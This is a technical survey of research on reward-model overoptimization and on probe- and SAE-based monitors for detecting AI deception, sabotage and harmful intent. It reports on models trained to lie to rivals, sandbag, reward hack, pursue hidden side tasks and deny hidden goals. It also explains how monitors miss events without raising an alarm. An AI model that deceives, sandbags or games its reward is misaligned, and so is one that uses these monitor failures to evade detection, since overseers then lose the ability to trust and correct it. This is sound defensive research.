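Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising a reward model's score after the true quality of the answers has started to fall. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its "gold" scores as labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized answers against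 the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and defined d as its square root. The gold score R, relative to the starting model, followed these curves:

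R = d (α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the point where true quality peaks:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
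| Distance where the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and the gold score has fallen to 0.66. The reward model's score for the selected answer has risen over the same range, so someone watching only that score would miss the decline.

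Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they were less prone to overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

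Training a new reward model periodically should help. If reinforcement learning covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the predicted gold score is

R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The researchers expected the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

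The curves date from 2022 and describe GPT-3 models, so they are better evidence for the general shape than for where a current model's curve would peak. They also leave out errors in the gold scores, such as when human judges would prefer an answer that only looks correct.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general hypothesis. It describes a reward score as a lossy compression of many human goals, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. Optimization then favors whichever high-scoring behavior is easiest to produce. This would explain why a reward model can look accurate on ordinary answers and fail once training has moved the language model towards unusual ones.

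### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer by chance, others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the five scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, or taking the average minus a penalty on disagreement,

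combined score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose the five models give answer A scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give answer B a score of 1.5. With λ = 0.5, the results are:

| | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average favors A because of one outlier, while the other two methods favor B.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-score experiment with open models. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, choosing by an ensemble's lowest score or by a score penalized for disagreement among its models did not lead to overoptimization, but choosing by the average score did when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean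 labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Ensembles help only when their members make different mistakes. All five models here started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons. If the training data led every member to overrate the same phrase, all five scores would be high, the variance would be low, and no method of combining the scores would reveal the error. Members that share an error are like duplicated latents in that the extra copies add no information.

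### The reward model that overvalued apologies

Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the language model kept apologizing because apologies raised its score, and training collapsed. They present the case as an illustration and don't measure how often the model apologized or how much each apology added to its score.

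The researchers then looked for signs of such exploitation inside the language model. For each prompt, they sorted 16 answers by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They ran each answer through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens, and compared these averages between answers. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting answers, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between an exploiting answer and a normal one.

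The two groups therefore differ in the model's activations. But repetitive apologies also differ from normal answers in their wording, so a simple text filter might separate them too. Average similarities also do not show how many individual answers a detector would classify correctly.

Their proposed repair, R2M, gives the reward model access to these activations and keeps updating it during training:

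1. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and R2M collects its last-layer activations.
2. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's own representation of the answer, and the final layer turns the result into a score.
3. The language model trains on these scores.
4. R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new preference pair, and trains only the attention module and the final layer.

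The last step's loss gives a weight of 0.7 to the usual pairwise loss and 0.3 to a term meant to spread out nearly identical scores. That term subtracts the average score, divides by the standard deviation, converts the results to probabilities and minimizes their entropy. As written, it does not depend on the size of the gaps, since scores of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of 0 and 10. With more answers, it favors patterns in which one answer stands out, whatever the prompt. Removing the term lowered the length-corrected win rate of the trained LLaMA3 model from 34.5% to 32.3%, so it seems to help, but perhaps not for the stated reason.

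R2M improved average results. On held-out preference pairs, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate. Adding the untrained module lowered this to about 69%, and training the module raised it to 77.4% with one language model and 78.6% with another. LLaMA3's length-corrected win rate was 28.4% with ordinary training and 34.5% with R2M. Replacing the activations with random noise lowered it to 25.4%, which suggests that the activations were useful.

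These results do not show that R2M would fix the apology problem, because its new preference pairs come from the reward model's own scores. If an apology scores 5 and a helpful answer scores 3, R2M labels the apology as preferred and trains the reward model to keep scoring it higher. The added activations might help the reward model distinguish the two answers, but no human label in this loop marks the apology as worse. The reported gains also do not measure whether the trained models apologized less.

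## Probes that learn a shortcut

Training fits a linear probe's single weight vector using only labelled examples. If a shortcut separates those examples as well as the intended property does, the loss does not favour the property over the shortcut.

### Two cues that predict the label equally well

Suppose a probe is meant to detect lies, and only two numbers in the activation matter. The first is the true signal, which is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. The second tracks an unrelated cue, such as the formatting of the prompt. In the training data it happens to be +3 for every lie and −3 for every honest answer. The probe could classify every training example correctly using either number alone.

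Cross-entropy training moves the weights by a multiple of each example's activation, towards lies and away from honest answers. Both kinds of example therefore add a multiple of (1, 3), and a probe that starts from zero always points in that direction. The cue gets three times the weight, and it is also three times as large, so it counts nine times as much. With s and c for the signs of the signal and the cue, the score is proportional to

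(1 × s) + (3 × 3c) = s + 9c

The same direction has the widest margin, meaning it can score every lie at 1 or above and every honest answer at −1 or below with the shortest weight vector. Using the signal alone requires weights of (1, 0), with a squared length of 1. Using the cue alone requires (0, 0.33), with a squared length of 0.11, while the mixture (0.1, 0.3) has a squared length of 0.10.

What happens in deployment depends on the cue:

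| Cue in deployment | Score for a lie | Score for an honest answer | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 10 | −10 | 100% | 1 |
| Absent | 1 | −1 | 100% | 1 |
| Unrelated to the label | 10 or −8 | −10 or 8 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Reversed | −8 | 8 | 0% | 0 |

When the cue reverses, every answer is wrong, which is worse than guessing. Flipping the probe's answers would make them all correct, but an operator without labelled examples from deployment would not know to do that. The second row is also optimistic, because real activations contain noise, which can easily hide a signal with so little weight.

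*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case. When a linear probe can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression tends towards the widest-margin direction, which favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. A few counterexamples in the training data may not prevent the probe from learning the shortcut. In one simulation, the spurious cue was five times as large as the signal and disagreed with the label on 10% of 1,000 examples. The probe used the cue for most examples and, when there were enough noise dimensions, fitted the exceptions by memorising their noise.

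### The question-mark latent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in 2025, in the same harmful-intent project where they found a difference in closing brackets. They took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. They then looked for the SAE latents whose values differed most between the two groups. One of the latents that best separated the groups seemed to be for question marks. The team read the data and found that the harmful examples were all instructions and that only the harmless ones contained questions.

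A probe trained on these prompts could have learned that questions are safe, and missed a user who asked how to make a weapon instead of demanding instructions. The team doubted that it would have noticed this problem using only linear probes, unless it had read the data by hand. But it cites work that found similar faults without an SAE, by looking at the ordinary text that a linear probe gives the highest scores.

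After the team made the formatting uniform, its linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on 3,850 prompts from other sources. These included prompts with two jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data, and harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. The team did not report how a probe trained on the uncleaned data would have done, so it is unclear how much the uniform formatting helped.

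### Truth probes that may read the prescribed answer

Cleaning the data is harder when the shortcut is part of the task. If developers train a "truth probe" on conversations in which the model is supposed to be honest, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could be detecting either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game.

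A system prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and tells rivals the opposite:

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on allies gets identical labels for the secret bit and the prescribed answer. On rivals the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. If it scores 0.1 for the secret bit, it scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. The model replies with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial so that the probe cannot succeed by predicting a particular letter.

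Jayabahu used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded honesty to allies and lies to rivals. Others were only instructed to deceive rivals. Under the original rewards, a model that lied to everyone still received an average of +0.25, and only Gemma learned to deceive rivals but not allies under the unmodified procedure. Llama and Qwen did so after changes to the training settings or the rewards.

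For each model, one probe trained on about 350 ally trials and another on 700 trials of both kinds. Both learned to predict the secret bit from the activation just before the answer. These are their AUROCs at the final layer, on about 150 new rival trials:

| Model | Lies to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
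| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, someone who saw only the ally-trained probe might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The other probe shows that the secret bit was still there. The ally-trained probes read it correctly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, so the result also depends on the layer.

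Each of the last two models gave rivals the same value every time, which was false about half the time by chance. An overall lying rate would make this look like intermittent deception, so Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate separately for each true value.

The prompt states the secret bit, so a probe could be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On Gemma, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 later, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe was reading something the model had computed. But no model in this version deceived rivals reliably, so the main result is untested there.

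Even a perfect probe may detect information that the model does not use. When Jayabahu pushed the rewarded Gemma's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

### Refitted and frozen probes

When researchers compare prompts or training checkpoints by training a new probe for each one, a change in the score may come from the probe instead of the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and used one as a reference. New probes for the other 14 had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a probe trained on the reference wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

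For one wording, the new probe and the frozen one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Tests on honest conversations therefore cannot show which of two probes will work on lies. But freezing is not always better, since a frozen probe trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on the queue version, where new probes reached 1.000.

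Attempts to predict when probes would reverse mostly failed. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 under instructions. This gap may reflect how consistently the models lied rather than whether they were trained or instructed, because the instructed model lied less reliably and made more mistakes with allies. In eight comparisons on other models, where the trained and instructed versions always lied to rivals and never to allies, the AUROC was 0.000 for both.

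Neither the lying rate nor the model's confidence in its answers explained the differences between models. An instructed Mistral model lied to every rival and told allies the truth only 53% of the time, yet gave an AUROC of 0.970. Every recorded model that was at least 98% honest with allies and at least 99% deceptive with rivals gave a below-chance score, but Jayabahu treats this as an observed pattern, not a rule.

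The remedy of training on both kinds of trial requires labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught lying. It also used twice as many examples, and without a comparison using equal numbers, it is unclear how much the extra examples helped.

### A probe below chance on prompted deception

Jayabahu cites two below-chance results from other work as motivation, but does not claim that aliasing caused either. One is an average AUROC of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning. The other is an AUROC of 0.374 for prompted deception, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

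Their baseline probe learns from pairs of prompts. One tells Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be honest, and the other tells it to pretend to be deceptive. Both continue with the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", and the researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot detect whether the statement is true. The label therefore records which instruction the model received, and the training data need not contain any lies.

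The probe scored 0.374 on questions from MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict facts they know. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about what the company knew of software faults, and the baseline probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to a truthful answer where the role calls for a lie. That would resemble the prescribed-answer reading in the secret-bit game, but nobody has tested whether this reaction explains the low score. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

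Changing the training prompts improved the probes' scores. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the factual statements and 2.7% for the layer. A pair about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. The average score across ten test sets rose from 0.689 with the baseline to 0.721 with the best single alternative, and to 0.797 when the researchers chose the best pair for each set after testing.

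The last figure is an upper bound, because the choice used the test results. On artificial data where the researchers knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the baseline for 12 of 16 types but was among the three best for only 8. Probes trained directly on examples from each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the information was available, but the baseline had learned the wrong direction for reading it.

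### Tests that set truth against other cues

To find out which cues existing probes follow, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests in which truth and a suspected cue disagree. They are deliberate versions of the reversed cue in the two-number example:

- **Compliance.** The model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the rule by using round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".
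- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples and a scoring rule reward false answers, so that the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.

All eight earlier probes failed at least one test. Many also failed on false statements that three language models made while playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. These failures were especially common when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated whether an answer was true.

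Whether a character's claims count as lies depends partly on the definition. The study labels a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that tracked what the character "believes" would fail this test, though it might be right about the character.

### More varied training data

von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and added examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false statements best in the character data. Its success on compliance is less surprising, because the added examples target that cue directly, but it also passed the tests for likelihood and persona belief.

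Probes can also learn writing style as a shortcut. According to Jayabahu, Sachin Kumar (2026) found that changing only the style made probes on models with 27 billion parameters perform no better than chance. Training on more varied styles restored nearly perfect detection. A probe can therefore learn to ignore a cue that developers know to vary, but this result gives little evidence about cues they have not thought of.

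*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to build a varied dataset. It has 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of tasks, with equal numbers of falsehoods and honest answers. The researchers controlled for transcript length and number of messages, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. Most examples end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which the assistant gives a true or false reply. The assistant can honestly admit to an earlier lie, or falsely confess to lying after an honest answer, so the probe cannot succeed just by spotting a suspicious conversation.

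Another suggestion is to use on-policy data, meaning answers the monitored model wrote itself. Off-policy data come from people or other models, and may differ from the model's own answers in ways a probe could exploit. But if the model wrote all the lies and other sources supplied the honest answers, a probe could learn to recognise the model's writing instead of its lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues added off-policy examples to their on-policy groups to prevent this.

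Their results suggest that on-policy training data are not always necessary. For almost all the models they monitored, they trained the probes only on off-policy data, yet the probes worked well on the models' own actions. The character study used on-policy answers mainly for testing. Neither study isolates the benefit of on-policy training.

### Choosing better directions

Developers can also keep the same training data and restrict which directions the probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other tasks, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and a false report about insider trading. They split the activations into principal components and kept the first 100.

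| Probe trained on role-play | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled target examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row shows that there was a direction that generalises. A search using labelled examples from the new task found it with an average of only 15 components for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging, even though the probe's weights still came from role-play alone. Choosing the components the original probe relied on most did no better than using all directions, as expected if that probe relied on shortcuts. Choosing those with the largest variance did not help on these two tasks either.

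Developers usually lack labelled examples from the new task. For the middle row, Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the training examples at the two extremes of each component and asked how likely the contrast was to carry over. This closed 78% of the gap to the labelled search on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. The third task gave little information because the original probe already scored 0.874 on it. All the results come from one model and one training set.

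Whitening needs neither labels nor a language model. It gives every direction the same variance, so a cue no longer gains weight just by being large. Holstege and colleagues' formula, with the settings from their simulation, gives the true signal a contribution of about 0.97 and the cue about 0.02. They found nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples, and a smaller but still large improvement when there were more. They also report better robustness on standard tests. But whitening needs some training examples in which the signal and the cue don't vary together, so it would change nothing in the two-number example, where they always do.

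If developers know the cue, they can remove it from the activations. Deleting the second number in the example would leave the probe with only the true signal. However, it is hard to know which direction to remove. In a version of the secret-bit game where the model answered with a digit, Jayabahu removed the direction that distinguishes the two possible digits and retrained the probe. The AUROC stayed at 0.000 on Gemma and fell only from 0.998 to 0.997 on Llama, so the suspected cue did not explain either result.

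### Strong results on deception and sabotage

Probes can generalise well despite these problems. Natarajan and colleagues describe a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025 on simple facts under honest and deceptive instructions. It reached AUROCs above 0.96 on strategic deception, including cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test. The probe that later scored 0.374 on MASK used the same pair of prompts, so good results on several kinds of deception do not guarantee the same on another.

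Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on AI agents that used software tools. Each agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden task that the user had not requested. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and used the difference between the probe's two scores. A cue elsewhere in the conversation tends to affect both scores alike, so the subtraction removes much of its influence. In the two-number example, a cue that adds 9 to both scores cancels out.

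The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was larger at a strict threshold where only 1% of harmless steps raised an alarm. There, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in sabotage runs than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. However, the researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so an operator who has to choose one in advance may get worse results.

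A probe might have succeeded just by detecting the instruction to do the hidden task. The test guards against this by counting steps before the sabotage begins as harmless, even though the instruction is already present. Results kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. The probe's design sometimes mattered too. On Kimi K3, simple linear probes reached 0.89, while two designs that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98.

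The probes also detected some lies that a text monitor could not. Eight models had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For five of them, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. For two others, its AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83. It was only 0.63 for the last model, which had learned to underperform in mathematics, perhaps because that model did not represent itself as having that goal. Measuring how strongly each model favoured admitting a lie over denying it worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908.

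Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for monitoring risky models but warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. In the longer agent runs, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid too many false alarms. An operator who does not know what form the misconduct will take may have trouble choosing what to ask.

### Probes in production

The probes that informed Gemini's defences against cyber misuse faced a different change between training and use. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on attacks placed inside very long collections of computer code. They also tested known jailbreaks and attacks disguised as stories. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed:

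| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks in stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

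An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The selected probe does this within windows of ten tokens and uses the score of the highest-scoring window, so a long harmless passage cannot dilute a short attack. It solved most of the long-prompt problem without any long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

The averaged probe's near-total failure on long attacks was probably due more to this dilution than to a shortcut, but it would have been just as hard to notice. The probe raised false alarms on only 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would have thought it worked well.

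The full results also qualify the paper's headline comparison, in which the selected probe makes fewer errors than language-model classifiers. On a weighted average that penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the probe's error was 2.64%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) but lower than the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%). The probe is still attractive because it costs far less to run, but it missed about twice as many of the story-based attacks as Flash did, even though the two missed the same share of short, undisguised ones.

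## How a monitor goes blind without an alarm, and how to test it

The average error of an SAE barely changes when it loses a rare concept, and a short formula gives the size of the change. Let f be the share of tokens on which the concept appears, E the squared error on an ordinary token, and E′ the squared error where the concept is present but no latent represents it. The average error is

(1 − f) E + f E′ = E + f (E′ − E)

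Suppose the concept appears on one token in a million and the error there is ten times the usual error. The average error rises by nine parts in a million, or 0.0009%. If the standard deviation of the error across tokens is about equal to its average, a sample needs about 49 billion tokens for that rise to equal two standard errors. The developer would also need to know the average error with the concept intact.

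Other averages hide rare misses in the same way. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves this for calibration error, which measures how far a detector's stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses add at most m/N to the error, so ten missed attacks among 100,000 inputs add at most 0.0001. One detector of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) had a calibration error of 0.06 over all inputs and 0.91 on the attacks alone.

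### Concepts that the model knows and the SAE lacks

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their SAEs had latents for things that Claude 3 Sonnet clearly knew. The model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. For each borough, the researchers ran a prompt that named it, took the five latents with the highest values on the last token, and had Sonnet describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that borough. They found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs in the largest SAE, which had about 12 million live latents, leaving around 13 boroughs without one.

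The test may overstate the gap slightly, since it would miss a borough latent that ranked sixth or had a poor description. But a concept's frequency in the training text predicted the gaps well. Chemical elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Templeton and colleagues estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with about a billion live latents, roughly 80 times as many as their largest had.

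A reconstruction can contain a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State could together identify New York City. A probe that reads many latents could use this combination, but a reviewer looking for a single latent labeled "New York City" would not find one.

Artificial data allow a stricter test because the researchers know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built activations from 3,200 features, with frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. The researchers gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all among the most frequent.

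An SAE can reconstruct so much with so few correct latents because some features fire far more often than others. In these data, the most frequent 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the rarer half produce about 0.7%. An SAE could lose that rarer half with almost no effect on its average error.

Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered if a latent's decoder vector points in nearly the same direction, but that latent might not fire when the feature is present. In a small toy experiment, some latents matched a feature by angle but never fired when the feature appeared alone. This is weak evidence about large SAEs, but it is a reason to test directly whether latents fire.

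A developer who compares SAEs by reconstruction error may even choose the worst one for safety. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, trained TopK SAEs on the output of one block of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and counted the latents for pornography, politics, violence and terrorism:

| k | Reconstruction error | Live latents | Safety latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 89.0% | 366 |
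| 200 | 0.0191 | 97.8% | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 92.2% | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 94.7% | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 94.3% | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest error had no safety latents, although 94% of its latents were alive. That setting is extreme, because it used 2,000 active latents to reconstruct an activation with 2,048 entries. But the number of safety latents was already falling between k = 200 and k = 1,000, while reconstruction kept improving.

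### From a faulty latent to a missed event

For a dashboard that lists labelled latents, the path from a fault to a missed event has six steps:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The model's activations represent the concept | Direct evidence for first letters and harmful intent |
| The SAE has no latent that fires reliably on it | Direct evidence for boroughs, first letters (through absorption) and artificial data |
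| The latents on the reviewer's list stay silent during the event | A small study of lying, and perhaps the Mythos Preview case |
| The usual quality figures look normal | Arithmetic, and direct evidence on artificial data |
| The reviewer treats the silence as a sign of safety | Inference |
| No other check catches the event | Inference |

No published case seems to have followed the whole path in a deployed system. The link from dead latents in particular is indirect, because we can't tell from a high share of dead latents which concepts are missing or whether those latents would have learned them.

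The evidence for the third step comes from *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which placed 38 language models in a game where lying about a secret role was the easiest way to win. Every model lied at least once. In a public SAE for a Gemma model, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate during most of the lies examined. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

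This study is preliminary and does not report how often each latent fired. The labels may have been wrong, and the model may represent a lie in a game differently from other deception. Still, a reviewer who trusted those labels would have missed the lies. In a second experiment, SAE latents did separate insider trading from refusals, but the latents that differed most were about topics such as securities regulation and trade execution, so they may be of little use for detecting deception elsewhere.

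Even a latent with an accurate label can miss many cases. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents with very high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages don't explain these failures, because people rated 79% of the new passages that didn't activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating passages.

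This test cannot assess latents for rare events. A latent must fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, or about once every 133,000 tokens, and must still fire when the passages are shortened. In SAEs with 1 million latents, these requirements excluded 79% of the latents.

Rewording a text can also stop a latent from firing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which latents stayed active in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Among latents that fired on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, an average of 64.5% stayed active with k = 32, but only 49.7% with k = 128. In the largest SAEs, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128. Raising k lets more latents fire, but the pre-activations near the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a latent below it. The study left out latents that fire on less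 than 0.5% of tokens, which include most of those a safety monitor would need.

### The harmful-intent comparison

Smith and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an SAE can discard information that a safety monitor needs. In their harmful-intent study, the linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on new sources and jailbreaks, but no single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 5 to 20 latents were nearly perfect on held-out prompts from the training sources but distinctly worse on new sources. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe that uses only a few concepts should have fewer shortcuts available.

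The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, which draws on every active latent. The table shows how much AUROC these probes lost compared with probes on the raw activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out prompts from the same sources | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's public SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The SAE after fine-tuning on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

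A developer who tested only on the training sources would have seen almost no loss, but on new sources the public SAE's loss was about 27 times as large. At an AUROC of 0.999, the probe misorders about 1 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Losing 0.048 raises this to about 49 in 1,000. Both probes are linear, so the difference must come from what the SAE omitted or distorted.

Before fine-tuning on chat data, the team resampled a random share of the latents, resetting them in case the existing ones were too specialised to learn new concepts. This made no clear difference to the probes, and neither did adding the probes' own training prompts to the SAE's data. The results were noisy, and the reset latents were not necessarily dead, so the experiment is weak evidence about reviving dead latents.

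It is also unclear why the SAE fell short. The team suspects a combination of causes: the model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, the SAE may lack some of them, and its latents may represent shortcuts as clearly as the true signal.

### Other tests of SAE-based detectors

Results from 2026 are more mixed. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets, holding out each in turn for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on unseen datasets was 0.912 for probes on raw activations and 0.838 for probes on SAE latents. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probes classified 76.2% of prompts correctly, and the raw-activation probes 68.3%. Whether SAE probes do worse therefore depends on the model, the SAE or both.

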